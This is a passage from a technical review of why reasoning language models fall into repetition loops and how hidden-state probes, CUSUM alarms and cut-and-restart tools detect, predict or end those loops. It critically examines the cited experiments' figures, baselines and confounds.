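because the distance t − i hasn't changed. The attention pattern therefore moves forward with the text and repeats in every cycle. The argument assumes that the vectors are nearly the same in each cycle, so it can't explain how they became so.

### From attention to confidence and back

In the proposed feedback loop, the model attends to repeated text, which makes it more confident of the token that followed last time. Choosing that token adds to the repeated text, which then receives more attention. Copying by induction heads would produce this effect.

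An invented example shows how quickly it can build up. Suppose one attention head gives each copy of a sentence a weight of 1 and the rest of the text a total weight of 4, so the share of attention on k copies is k/(k + 4). Suppose also that only two next tokens are possible, that the logit of the token continuing the loop is higher than the other's by six times this share, and that the temperature is 1.0.

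| Copies so far | Attention on the copies | Increase from the last copy | Chance of continuing the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | – | 77% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 13.3 points | 88% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 5.6 points | 97% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 2.2 points | 98.6% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 0.7 points | 99.3% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 0.1 points | 99.6% |

The head follows the same rule throughout, and only the number of copies changes. Attention and confidence both rise, as they do in real loops. These changes get smaller with each cycle, so the head's output is almost the same from one late cycle to the next, which would look like state collapse if measured by cosine similarity.

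### How training can make confidence build up

The star-graph experiments show one way a model could learn to become more confident as it repeats itself. Pipis and colleagues included some training routes that only went back and forth between the start and the root. When these made up one route in a thousand, the probability of another return, recorded at every visit to the root in greedy runs on 4,000 new graphs, climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without them, the probability stayed near 0.3 in the version whose ordinary routes included some wrong turns.

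A few examples are enough because each repetition is strong evidence that the route is looping. A given round trip between the start and the root has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on an ordinary route and 1 on a looping route. By Bayes' rule, each round trip observed multiplies the odds that the route is looping by 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

A perfect learner that has seen the walk only go back and forth should assign a return to the start a probability of 30% on the first visit to the root, 39% on the fourth, 60% on the fifth, 84% on the sixth and 96% on the seventh. Growing confidence in another repeat can therefore be correct when text has already repeated several times. Pipis and colleagues didn't test whether real models learn this from the repetitive text in their training data.

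A similar effect appeared in the experiment where the model kept choosing the same path, although it took 1% of looping routes instead of 0.1%. The average probability of the most visited path rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. The runs that reached the tenth visit had also started at 0.21, so the rise doesn't seem to be a selection effect in which only the runs that favoured one path from the beginning lasted that long.

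The build-up in confidence only takes effect once a loop has begun. When the ordinary training routes favoured unvisited paths, the model still solved every test with greedy decoding and never repeated a path, even though the training data included looping routes. Pipis and colleagues therefore call the build-up a catalyst, because it makes a loop harder to leave after something else has started it. Studies of older language models also found that confidence rises with repetition.

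### Cause or consequence

A transformer computes its hidden states entirely from the text so far. If the recent text is the same in two cycles, and most of the attention goes to recent text, the hidden states should be nearly the same. That would be true of any transformer, including one about to stop repeating itself. State collapse may therefore be a result of the repetition.

If repeated text makes the model's internal states nearly identical, those states could help a loop continue, since they lead to nearly identical predictions. But they can't explain the first repeat, because no text has repeated before then. The baselines that Duan and colleagues used come from text that doesn't repeat, so a difference between them and the looping text could reflect the failure or just the repeated words.

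One control would be legitimate repetition, such as a long decimal expansion of 1/7 that the model writes correctly and then ends. If the same collapse occurs there, it is a sign of repetition in general. A second control would be to paste ten copies of a sentence into a normal trace and let the model continue. If its states collapsed but it then went on to write something new, collapse alone wouldn't be enough to keep it in a loop. Researchers could also intervene in a real loop by hiding the repeated text from attention, or by replacing some hidden states with those from a run that didn't loop (patching).

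#### Legitimate repetition

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these controls in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*. Most of their detailed analysis uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes images as well as text. They made it loop by giving it altered images or text designed to cause repetition.

The researchers compared each layer's contributions to the hidden state at positions one repeat apart. They looked for the layer where these contributions changed least, relative to normal text, and stayed steady across neighbouring layers. This layer was always one of the first four in loops, but fell between layers 9 and 18 in normal outputs. Outputs with legitimate repetition followed the normal pattern, which suggests that repeated words alone don't produce the early-layer signal.

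This is the best available evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the method measures loops and normal text differently. It compares positions one repeat apart only if a repeated unit covers more than half of the output. Otherwise, as with normal text and legitimate repetition that fills less of the output, it compares neighbouring tokens, which are usually different words and should give larger differences. The inputs that caused the loops also differed from the normal ones, which could explain the early-layer signal.

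#### Forced repetition

None of these studies compared forced and spontaneous loops in a reasoning model. Researchers have used constructed repetition to study ordinary language models. According to a survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), this work found neurons in the middle layers that detect repeated patterns and neurons in the higher layers that strengthen copying.

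Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue the student's unfinished traces, and it escaped the final loop in I-7 but not the one in I-5. They didn't compare hidden states in these runs, so it isn't known whether the teacher's states differed when it escaped.

#### Patching hidden states

Zhang and colleagues also tried patching, using pairs of prompts that differed only in an added ending designed to cause a loop. At the first layer, they replaced selected values in the looping run's hidden state with those from the normal run, which reduced the share of outputs that looped from 100% to 20%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen values reduced it to 60%, so the selected values mattered more, but a fairly arbitrary disturbance also prevented many loops.

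The output lengths suggest that the patch cancelled the effect of the added ending before any loop began. Looping outputs ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, while normal answers averaged 11. After patching, the average was 828. If the 20% that still looped ran to the limit, the rest must have averaged about 11 tokens, the same as normal answers. The result provides little evidence about how a loop continues once it is running.

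Zhang and colleagues then did the reverse by adding the difference between looping and normal runs to normal runs. The outputs broke down after about two tokens, but none looped. The early-layer signal therefore isn't enough to cause a loop.

#### Hiding the repeated text

Xu and colleagues came closest to blocking attention while a model was looping. A model's key-value cache stores the vectors that later tokens need to attend to earlier ones, so deleting a token's entry stops all later tokens from attending to it. When their system detected a loop, it deleted the entries for the repeated text and kept those for the first 32 tokens, some of the recent text that wasn't repeated, and a thin sample of everything in between.

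They tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B on prompts designed to cause loops. The test set is called LoopBench but is unrelated to the LoopBench described earlier. Half of the prompts require extracting data from long documents, and the other half require repeated rounds of drafting and correction. The table gives the looping rates for Qwen3-1.7B under greedy decoding.

| What the model could attend to | Data extraction | Repeated correction |
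|---|---|---|
| All earlier text | 100% | 93.5% |
| The first tokens and the most recent ones | 100% | 97.2% |
| Tokens that had received the most attention | 100% | 99.8% |
| Text with the detected repeats removed | 1.3% | 2.7% |

When only the first and most recent tokens were kept (the two arms of the V), the model looped about as often as before. Removing the repeated text nearly eliminated the loops. This is good evidence that access to it keeps a loop going, and it fits the feedback account better than any of the measurements above do.

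The test is imperfect because the deletion also removed much of the older text. But pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for a loop, still left a looping rate of 79.8%, so losing context doesn't explain the whole effect. A stricter control would be to wait for the loop and then delete an equal amount of text that wasn't repeated. Xu and colleagues also counted a loop only if the output reached at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed, which excluded outputs that repeated themselves and then ended early.

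### How far the findings extend

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed hidden states and attention mainly in the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The two models they examined most closely are more alike than this suggests, because the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen model.

Zhang and colleagues compared positions one repeat apart, which is the closest thing to an independent replication of the cycle-by-cycle measurement. They found the early-layer signal in a text-only model and a reasoning model too, although these loops were also induced. In the first two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the size of the change made by attention stayed within its normal range during loops. This limits the attention account, because if attention strengthens a loop by making larger changes to the hidden state, it must do so in later layers.

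Different models may also loop for different reasons. Lazaridis and colleagues reduced looping in several Gemma 4 models by editing their weights, but the edit that worked differed between models, and they don't claim to have found a complete circuit for loops. When they asked the 31-billion-parameter model for every episode of *The Wire*, five of eight outputs looped with thinking on and none did with thinking off. The weights were the same in both cases, so a full explanation would have to include what the model had written before the loop as well as the mechanism that produces the repetition.

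## Training a probe to detect or predict loops

Hidden states in looping text differ from those in normal text, and a simple classifier, called a probe, can learn the difference even if nobody knows what causes it. Probes are good at detecting a loop that has already begun but much less reliable at predicting one while the wording is still changing. Some of their apparent success at prediction may come from simpler signals, such as the length of the trace or the difficulty of the problem.

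### How to build one

WordSaladChopper, Xie and colleagues' tool for cutting word salad out of traces, contains a simple probe. To train it, they first collected 1,000 traces from each model they wanted to monitor, one for each question in s1K, a public set of competition-style questions in maths, science and logic.

They labelled the traces automatically. First they marked the word-salad chunks with the similarity rule described earlier, comparing each chunk only with the previous 100. They then looked for the chopping point, the first place where several marked chunks came in a row. Finally, they relabelled every chunk before that point 0 and every chunk from there on 1, including chunks that repeated nothing. They reasoned that the trace may as well stop at the chopping point. As a result, the probe learns to tell whether the trace has passed the point where it should have stopped, rather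 than whether a chunk is a repeat.

When looking for the neurons involved in loops, Lazaridis and colleagues instead compared tokens well before the loop with tokens well inside it, leaving out the 50 on either side of its start. This gives cleaner examples of both classes, but a probe trained this way would have no examples from the stretch where an early alarm is most useful.

The next choice is which hidden states to give the probe. Xie and colleagues use the final layer's state at each blank line. Blank lines are common in reasoning traces and carry little meaning, whereas a word like "Wait" would add its own meaning to the hidden state. But a loop inside a single paragraph contains no blank lines, so the probe gets no input during the loop. The final loop in the I-7 trace stays within one paragraph until the budget runs out, so the probe would have missed it. Duan and colleagues avoid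 this problem by averaging the final layer's states over each sentence.

The probe is one linear layer followed by a function that turns its output into a score between 0 and 1. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the layer has 3,584 weights and a constant. Looping and normal chunks rarely occur in equal numbers, so Xie and colleagues balanced the training set. Otherwise the probe could do well by nearly always giving the more common answer.

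Because of balancing, the probe's score has to be corrected before it can be read as the chance of a loop in ordinary use. Converting the score s to odds, s/(1 − s), and multiplying by the real odds that a chunk is looping gives the corrected odds. If one chunk in ten is looping, the real odds are 1/9, so a score of 0.5 means a 10% chance of a loop and a score of 0.9 means a 50% chance.

Xie and colleagues leave the scores uncorrected. To avoid false alarms from isolated high scores, they flag a loop only when two consecutive chunks score above 0.5, or five if the chunks are shorter than ten tokens. Running the probe adds at most about 0.4% to the generation time.

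The last step is to test the probe on problems it hasn't seen. Xie and colleagues trained their probe on s1K and tested it on four other sets of problems without further fitting. This is a much harder test than holding back some of the training chunks, because neighbouring chunks of a looping trace are almost copies of one another, and a random split would put nearly the same hidden states in the training and test sets.

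### Recognizing a loop

The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AUROC, also written AUC, is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen looping chunk a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect probe 100%.

| Test set | Accuracy, T = 0 | AUROC, T = 0 | Accuracy, T = 0.6 | AUROC, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.72% | 98.63% | 91.42% | 96.22% |
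| MATH-500 | 92.31% | 95.95% | 88.14% | 95.26% |
| AIME 2025 | 89.77% | 95.84% | 77.96% | 80.15% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 93.52% | 97.89% | 93.80% | 96.96% |

Seven of the eight AUROC values are above 95%, which is impressive for a single linear layer on unfamiliar problems. Accuracy is harder to interpret because, unlike AUROC, it depends on the mix of chunks in the test. At a temperature of 0.6, only 10.9% of this model's chunks on AIME 2025 were word salad by the similarity rule. On that mix, a classifier that called every chunk normal would be right 89.1% of the time, more often than the trained probe. The relabelled chunks would have a different mix, and therefore a different baseline.

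The probe's AUROC was only 80.15% on AIME 2025, the setting closest to real use because it combines hard problems with the recommended temperature. Mislabelled chunks may partly explain the low score. Only 14% of the chunks after the chopping point were word salad, so if the test chunks were relabelled in the same way as the training chunks, about six in seven of those labelled "looping" were ordinary text. But the probe still reached 95.26% on MATH-500, where only 22% were word salad. Chance may also play a part, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and few of them produce loops at this temperature.

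Trace length is another possible explanation. At temperature 0.6, the model's traces averaged about 15,300 tokens on AIME 2025, compared with 3,600 on MATH-500 and 6,200 on GPQA-Diamond. A very long trace is usually looping under greedy decoding, but often isn't on AIME at temperature 0.6. A probe that had partly learned to react to how far into a trace it was would therefore do badly on this test.

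A probe that is accurate on individual chunks can still raise false alarms on many normal traces. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 5% of normal chunks, its errors are independent, and the alarm goes off after two flags in a row. The chance of a false alarm from any given pair of consecutive chunks is 0.25%, but the chance of at least one over a normal trace of 300 chunks is about 51%. Real errors aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and it can't be calculated from per-chunk accuracy alone.

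Duan and colleagues got even better results on LoopBench. They trained a linear classifier and two more flexible ones on hidden states from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% for both numerical and statement loops, and the linear classifier did as well as the others. However, the task is easy because once a sentence has repeated many times, its hidden states in successive cycles are almost identical, so the classifier only has to pick out a tight cluster of points.

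A program that counts repeated n-grams can also recognize a verbatim loop, and it needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compare their probes with such a program. String matching also takes far less computation than the embedding method that Xie and colleagues rejected as too slow. To justify the training and access it requires, a probe should catch loops that string matching misses, or catch loops sooner.

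### Recognizing reworded loops

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested probes on repetition that string matching misses. They collected about 10,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus on maths and science questions. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each trace contained obviously pointless repetition, such as reaching an answer and repeatedly checking it without adding anything new. These labels cover semantic loops as well as verbatim ones.

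Zhang and colleagues' probe uses speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small extra module draft the next few tokens and the main model check them. Several recent models include such a module, and it has already processed the text by the time the probe runs. They add one to five trained vectors to the end of the text, run only the extra module on them, and pass its output to a linear classifier.

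They tested it on 200 traces, half of them repetitive, with three sizes of Qwen3.5:

| Method | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on the last token's hidden state | 87.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| MultiMax, which looks for the strongest signal at any token | 87.0% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Speculative Probing, one added vector | 88.0% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Speculative Probing, five added vectors | 89.0% | 89.5% | 88.5% |

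The probes' accuracies all lie between 87.0% and 91.5%. The new method's best result is two points above the plain network on the same model, a difference of four traces out of 200 that could easily be luck. More importantly, the last hidden state of a trace already contains most of the information the probes need. GPT-5.4-mini, judging the same traces without any training examples, was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

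These traces were all shorter than 8,192 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about loops that fill a 30,000-token budget. It mostly measures needless checking in traces of ordinary length. Traces with a lot of needless checking are presumably longer, and the comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only length.

### Predicting a loop before it starts

Duan and colleagues also tried to raise the alarm before the first verbatim repeat. They did this only for statement loops, because numerical ones can be part of the calculation. They score each new sentence i with their linear classifier, which gives a number x(i), and watch for a lasting rise in the scores. To do this they use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from statistics for detecting when a series of measurements has shifted:

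S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + x(i) − r), starting from S(0) = 0.

The reference value r is the average score in normal traces. A sentence that scores above r raises S, and one that scores below r lowers it, but S never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when S has been above a threshold h for p sentences in a row, where p is called the persistence.

Take r = −2, h = 5 and p = 2, and suppose five sentences score −2.5, −1, 0, 1 and 1.5.

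| Sentence | Score x | x − r | S | Above 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Yes, once |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | Yes, twice in a row: alarm |

CUSUM can also raise an alarm when no single score indicates looping. If every sentence scored −1, the classifier would label each one normal, because only scores above zero indicate looping. But S would rise by 1 with each sentence, pass 5 at the sixth and trigger the alarm at the seventh.

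Duan and colleagues tuned the method separately for each of eight models, with a persistence of 3 to 5. They tested it under greedy decoding on at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces per model. The last column shows the results when the alarm went off as soon as S passed the threshold.

| Model | Loops predicted | Normal traces with a false alarm | Average warning, in tokens | Predicted / false alarms with p = 1 |
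|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 82% / 44% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 | 82% / 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 | 84% / 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 78% / 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 72% / 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 82% / 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 84% / 62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 | 86% / 58% |

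Classifiers that recognize loops with at least 99% accuracy predict only 64% to 76% of them, and they raise a false alarm in about a quarter to a third of normal traces. Duan and colleagues describe these false alarm rates as low, but they are low only compared with the last column. There are too few traces to compare the models reliably. For example, with 12 false alarms in 50 traces, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%.

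The results still show that the probe can predict loops to some extent, since alarms were more than twice as common in traces that went on to loop as in those that didn't. The warning times are less informative, because an alarm counts as a successful prediction no matter how long before the loop it comes. A false alarm early in a trace that happens to loop later therefore counts as a success with a very long warning time.

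The false alarm rates are also hard to reconcile with how Duan and colleagues say they set the threshold. They took the highest value S reached in 50 normal traces and multiplied it by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5. To set off a false alarm, a normal test trace would therefore have to exceed all 50. If the test traces were of the same kind, the chance of that would be at most 1 in 51, or about 2%. The actual rate was at least 12 times that. Either the normal test traces differed in kind from those 50, or the threshold was lower than described.

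The choice of reference value probably makes false alarms more likely. With r at the average for normal text, S drifts up and down at random in a normal trace, and the longer the trace, the higher S is likely to climb. If a normal trace averages −1.9 instead of −2, S gains an average of 0.1 per sentence and reaches a threshold of 5 after about 50 sentences. The usual remedy is to set r about halfway between the normal average and the average expected after the change. If sentences before a loop averaged 1, r would be −0.5, and normal text would lower S by an average of 1.5 per sentence. However, the alarm would come later. In the worked example, S would have reached only 4 by the fifth sentence.

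### How often the alarm is right

Half of the traces in these tests looped. In ordinary use most traces don't loop, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. Suppose 5% of traces loop, which is close to the rate in Duan and colleagues' AIME 2025 test, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on two of 30 problems at a temperature of 0.6. Out of 1,000 traces, 50 will loop, and at a detection rate of 74% the alarm will predict 37 of them. It will also go off in 24% of the 950 normal traces, which is 228. Only 37 of the 265 alarms, or about one in seven, will be correct.

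| Share of traces that loop | Correct alarms per 1,000 traces | False alarms per 1,000 traces | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 238 | 3% |
| 5% | 37 | 228 | 14% |
| 20% | 148 | 192 | 44% |
| 50% | 370 | 120 | 76% |

The false alarm rate would have to fall below 4% for half of the alarms to be right when 5% of traces loop. The rate on everyday problems may well be lower than 24%, because LoopBench's problems demand very long derivations, which give S more time to drift, but this needs to be measured on the system's own traffic. Whether one correct alarm in seven is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. It could be acceptable if the alarm only triggers a check of the text that takes little compute, but cutting off the reasoning would spoil six good traces for every loop caught.

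### Predicting failure from the first few hundred tokens

Oladri and colleagues tried to predict much earlier still. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B again on the 200 older AIME problems, this time recording its hidden states between the 50th and 300th tokens. They trained a linear probe on these states to predict whether the trace would finish within 10,000 tokens. In this run, 124 of the 200 traces did.

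Oladri and colleagues tested all 28 layers at token 150. Layer 20 did best, with an AUC of 0.608, where 0.5 is chance. This figure is inflated because it is the highest of 28 and because they flipped any result below chance, so that an AUC of 0.45 would count as 0.55. The result also varied by 0.080 between splits of the data, more than the gap between layer 20 and the first layer, whose AUC was 0.536. With 3,584 numbers per hidden state and only about 160 traces to train on, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

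Oladri and colleagues compared the probe with a baseline that doesn't use the hidden states. The baseline uses seven features of the output, including the entropy, the share of repeated word pairs and triples, and the number of tokens. At layer 16, the probe beat it at eight of nine positions, with an average lead of 0.035 over all nine. A permutation test, which shuffles the results to see how often chance alone would produce such an average lead, gave p = 0.063. This p-value, which doesn't apply to the 0.608, is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and they accept that 200 problems are too few to confirm the effect.

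A problem's number on the AIME is a better predictor than the probe of whether the model will finish. The problems get harder from number 1 to number 15. In the original run, the model failed to finish 41 of the 59 problems numbered 11 to 15, but only 46 of the other 141. A rule that flags only problems 11 to 15 has an AUC of 0.656. A deployed system can't look up a problem's number, but the model has processed the problem's text, and its early hidden states may well reflect how hard the problem looks. Oladri and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they will finish "well before it becomes externally observable", but on these figures, the probe's output may be only a weak estimate of difficulty.

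### Clues that can mislead a probe

Position in the trace is the most obvious of these clues, because hidden states carry information about it. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell which tenth of a trace a token came from. On three small models, the probes were right 27–36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which they left out of training, accuracy fell to 13–25%. They warn that the probes may be detecting the token's position and the typical length of a trace rather than progress towards an answer.

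A probe trained on Xie and colleagues' labels can score well by tracking how far into the trace a chunk is. Within a looping trace, every chunk labelled 1 comes after every chunk labelled 0, so position alone separates the two classes perfectly. Position separates them less well across traces, because loops start at different points and some traces never loop, but late chunks will still mostly be labelled 1 and early ones 0.

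One of their examples shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. On a MATH-500 problem, the 7-billion-parameter model kept returning to the question of why its step-by-step addition of 6270 and 3737 gave 9997 instead of 10,007. The probe scored a sentence about this near zero at chunk 209 and a reworded version 0.00004 at chunk 255. At chunk 430, it scored another sentence about it 1.000. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the signal gets stronger as repetitions accumulate. That is plausible, but the score could also have risen because the sentence came later in the reasoning.

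Three tests could help show whether a probe detects looping or only position in the trace. Researchers could compare looping chunks with normal chunks from the same position in traces of similar length. They could also put a repetitive passage near the start of a trace and see whether the probe's score rises, or train a classifier on position alone and report how well it does.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison like the last one on a related problem, finding the step at which a wrong solution can no longer be corrected. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters restart from many points in each trace, and noted where the restarts almost stopped reaching the right answer. They then trained probes to find the same step from the hidden states.

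Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. The rule always places the fatal step at the same fraction of the trace, because that step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the trace for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the larger. On 2,289 traces from problems it hadn't seen, a probe trained directly on the smaller model's fatal steps did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The one probe they tested on the larger model did worse than the rule in all five runs. Averaging several probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain some extra information. They also note that their labels were noisy, which limits how well any method could do.

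The same study shows that a baseline made from the text can be strong. A probe that predicted whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that a probe's AUROC must be at least 0.05 higher than the baseline's to count as using information from the hidden states, and this one's wasn't. None of the results on loops would meet that standard yet, and most come without a baseline of this kind. The obvious baseline for Duan and colleagues' predictions is the number of recent sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait", since these are common just before a statement loop.

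Each model also needs its own probe. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM4.1-8B both use hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but the number in a given position needn't mean the same thing in both, so a probe trained on one won't work on the other. Xie and colleagues train a new classifier for every model and warn that performance may vary between models and tasks. A probe is worth retesting after any further training of the model, since that can change the hidden states too.

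A probe that scores well on familiar data may do worse on data from another source, even with the same model. Zhang and colleagues took probes trained to recognize unsafe prompts and tested them on prompts from a different source. MultiMax, the most accurate probe on the original data, dropped from 80.5% to 69.0%, while Speculative Probing stayed at about 79%. They didn't run this test on probes for loops.

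### Are models "self-aware" of their loops?

Xie and colleagues base their claim that models are self-aware of their loops on the success of their linear classifier. That success does show that the final layer at a blank line contains information related to looping that a single weighted sum can extract. This information must come from the preceding text, because the blank line itself is the same whether or not the model is looping.

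A model has to keep track of repeated text to predict what comes next, so we should expect its hidden states to encode that the text is repetitive, just as they encode its language. This isn't enough to show that the model is aware of looping, because it may not represent the repetition as a problem or as something it is doing itself.

The Speculative Probing results support the more modest reading. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote all the traces, but the probes worked on the hidden states of other models that were only reading them. The probes reached 82.5% to 87.0% even with MiniCPM4.1-8B, which comes from a different company. These models weren't looping themselves, and their hidden states reflected repetition in the text they read. Part of what Xie and colleagues found could be the same signal, in a model that had written the repetitive text itself.

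What a probe finds also depends on how it is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states, with different labels and designs. They then compared how each probe scored wrong solutions with one fatal step and wrong solutions that another attempt could still have rescued. One probe gave the solutions with a fatal step the higher score 76% of the time, and the other did so only 40% of the time. These opposite results suggest that the hidden states contain many kinds of information and that the training labels determine which of them a probe extracts. They also make it hard to read a probe's output as the model's own opinion of its work, since the model would have to hold two opposite opinions at once.

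*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can predict whether an answer will be right before the model gives it. ("Looped" here means that the model passes the text through the same layers several times, not that it repeats itself.) The paper describes this result as "operational" introspection, a safer term that it defines by what a probe can extract from the hidden states, not by what the model reports.

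Three tests could strengthen Xie and colleagues' claim. Researchers could ask a looping model whether it is making progress and check whether its answers match the probe's scores. They could test whether the scores distinguish a model's own loops from identical text that someone else pasted in. They could also change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the model leaves the loop. This last test can fail even when a probe works well. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which steering two models along the direction of a probe for correct answers didn't consistently improve accuracy.

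The behaviour of the looping models also counts against the stronger claim that a model knows it is looping. Under greedy decoding on GPQA-Diamond, about 96% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks after the chopping point were still word salad. Any such knowledge has almost no effect on what the model writes next, so an outside system has to read the signal and act on it.

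## Stopping or shortening a loop during generation

Once a system has detected a loop, it can cut the trace and resume from an earlier point, insert a sentence that names the problem, or steer the model by changing its hidden states. Cutting is the crudest method and has the best evidence for ending loops. Most steering methods are designed to shorten traces, and few tests of them count loops.

Shortening traces and breaking loops both save tokens, so a drop in the average token count doesn't show which of the two happened. Suppose 90 of 100 traces finish after 4,000 tokens and the other 10 loop until they reach a limit of 32,000, for an average of 6,800. Making the finished traces 25% shorter lowers the average to 5,900 but stops none of the loops. Ending each loop at 8,000 tokens lowers the average to 4,400 without changing the other 90 traces.

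### Cutting and restarting

Once WordSaladChopper's probe has flagged enough chunks in a row, the tool deletes the latest chunk and adds a fixed sentence: "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then continues with a new token budget. In most of the tests by Xie and colleagues, this budget was 4,000, compared with 32,000 for the first attempt. It was 8,000 for the two Qwen-based models on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6.

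The table shows accuracy and average length without and with the tool. Xie and colleagues left AIME 2025 out of this comparison at temperature 0 because the result of a single pass over 30 problems can vary a lot.

| R1 distillation and test | Accuracy, T = 0 | Tokens, T = 0 | Accuracy, T = 0.6 | Tokens, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 72.2% → 72.6% | 8,126 → 4,253 | 81.6% → 80.4% | 4,485 → 4,065 |
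| Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | – | – | 21.7% → 21.7% | 16,462 → 13,591 |
| Qwen-1.5B, GPQA-Diamond | 32.8% → 31.8% | 23,449 → 10,004 | 35.9% → 35.4% | 7,790 → 5,708 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 87.6% → 86.8% | 4,925 → 3,399 | 90.8% → 90.4% | 3,597 → 3,215 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | – | – | 37.9% → 36.3% | 15,305 → 12,239 |
| Qwen-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 45.0% → 42.4% | 12,974 → 6,027 | 43.4% → 43.4% | 6,201 → 5,345 |
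| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 79.2% → 80.4% | 5,556 → 3,684 | 83.6% → 83.8% | 3,899 → 3,641 |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | – | – | 28.8% → 29.2% | 14,358 → 13,768 |
| Llama-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 38.9% → 38.9% | 11,969 → 7,292 | 44.4% → 44.4% | 7,061 → 6,604 |

On these tests, the tool saves 31–57% of tokens under greedy decoding and 4–27% at a temperature of 0.6, where there are fewer loops to cut. Accuracy changes little, and the largest drop is five questions out of 198, for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond. Xie and colleagues report a gain of 0.20 points for that model on MATH-500 under greedy decoding, but the accuracies they list show a loss of 0.8 points.

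The chopper's large token reductions under greedy decoding are less useful than they look. On MATH-500, the smallest model got 72.6% right using 4,253 tokens with greedy decoding and the chopper, and 81.6% right using 4,485 tokens at a temperature of 0.6 without it. Changing the temperature adds no overhead and needs no probe, so the chopper should be judged by how much it improves results at 0.6.

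#### Why the restart matters

Xie and colleagues also tried cutting without the restart, using the 7-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.6.

| Test | No cut | Cut only | Cut and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.76% | 78.24% | 89.69% |
| MATH-500 | 90.80% | 83.20% | 89.60% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 29.17% | 37.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.43% | 42.93% | 43.43% |

On GSM8K, cutting alone lost about 152 correct answers out of 1,319. A trace that loops to its limit rarely contains a correct answer, so most of those 152 traces must have been progressing toward one when the tool stopped them. The restart therefore gives a looping model another chance and also recovers answers lost to false alarms. A system that cuts on this probe's signal and returns the output so far would do noticeably worse than one that doesn't intervene.

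The accuracies after the restart are slightly uncertain, because the main results list 36.25% on AIME 2025 (87 correct attempts out of 240, instead of 91) for what seems to be the same configuration.

#### What happens after the restart

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some traces loop again after the restart, but don't report how many. They report that cutting lowered the share of word-salad tokens on GPQA-Diamond from about 62% to 4% for the 7-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding. That figure describes the text after the cut, so it can't be used as a loop rate after the restart. The small budget limits how long a second loop can run. Xie and colleagues suggest cutting repeatedly, or closing the reasoning and making the model answer once the extra budget runs out.

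Where the tool cuts may affect how often loops return. In the algorithm Xie and colleagues published, it deletes only the latest chunk, so the first flagged chunk and any earlier repeats remain for the model to copy. Cutting back to before the loop began should work better, because deleting repeated text from the key-value cache nearly eliminated loops in the LoopGuard tests, and even QwQ-32B got stuck when it had to continue from its student's final loop on problem I-5. However, Xie and colleagues didn't compare cutting points.

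### Inserting a sentence when a state recurs

STARS, the system presented in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), uses hidden states to determine when to intervene. It intervenes only by adding words, and leaves the existing text in place.

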